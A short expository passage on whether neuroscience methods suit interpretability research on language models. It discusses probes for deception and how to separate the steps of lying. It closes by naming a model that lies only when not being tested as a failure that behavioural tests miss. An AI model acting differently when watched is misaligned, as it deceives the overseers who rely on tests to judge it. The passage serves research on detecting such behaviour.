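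### Doubts about neuroscience as a guide

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that working upwards from small parts, as neuroscientists have tried to do, rarely explains complex systems, and that interpretability researchers should study patterns across many units instead. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues defend the comparison with neuroscience in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), but share some of this doubt. They cite the judgment that projects to map the brain's connections "overpromised and underdelivered". Detailed maps didn't reveal what the circuits compute, partly because brain parts and mental functions rarely correspond one to one.

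Vilas and colleagues draw a different lesson from research on speech. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits speech depends on, but they only understood the circuits' functions better after they proposed the steps of the computation. For lying, the steps might include recalling the correct answer, deciding not to give it and choosing a false one. A probe for "deception" could respond to any of these, and researchers could design prompts that separate them.

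Researchers have better access to language models than to brains, which is another reason not to copy neuroscience too closely. Many of its methods exist because researchers can record only a small, noisy part of the brain, and on the computer chip they produced misleading results even with complete data. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) still see value in interpretability researchers borrowing these methods and neuroscientists later adopting improved versions. But Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the safety failures that behavioural tests miss, and a model that lies only when it isn't being tested would be one such failure.
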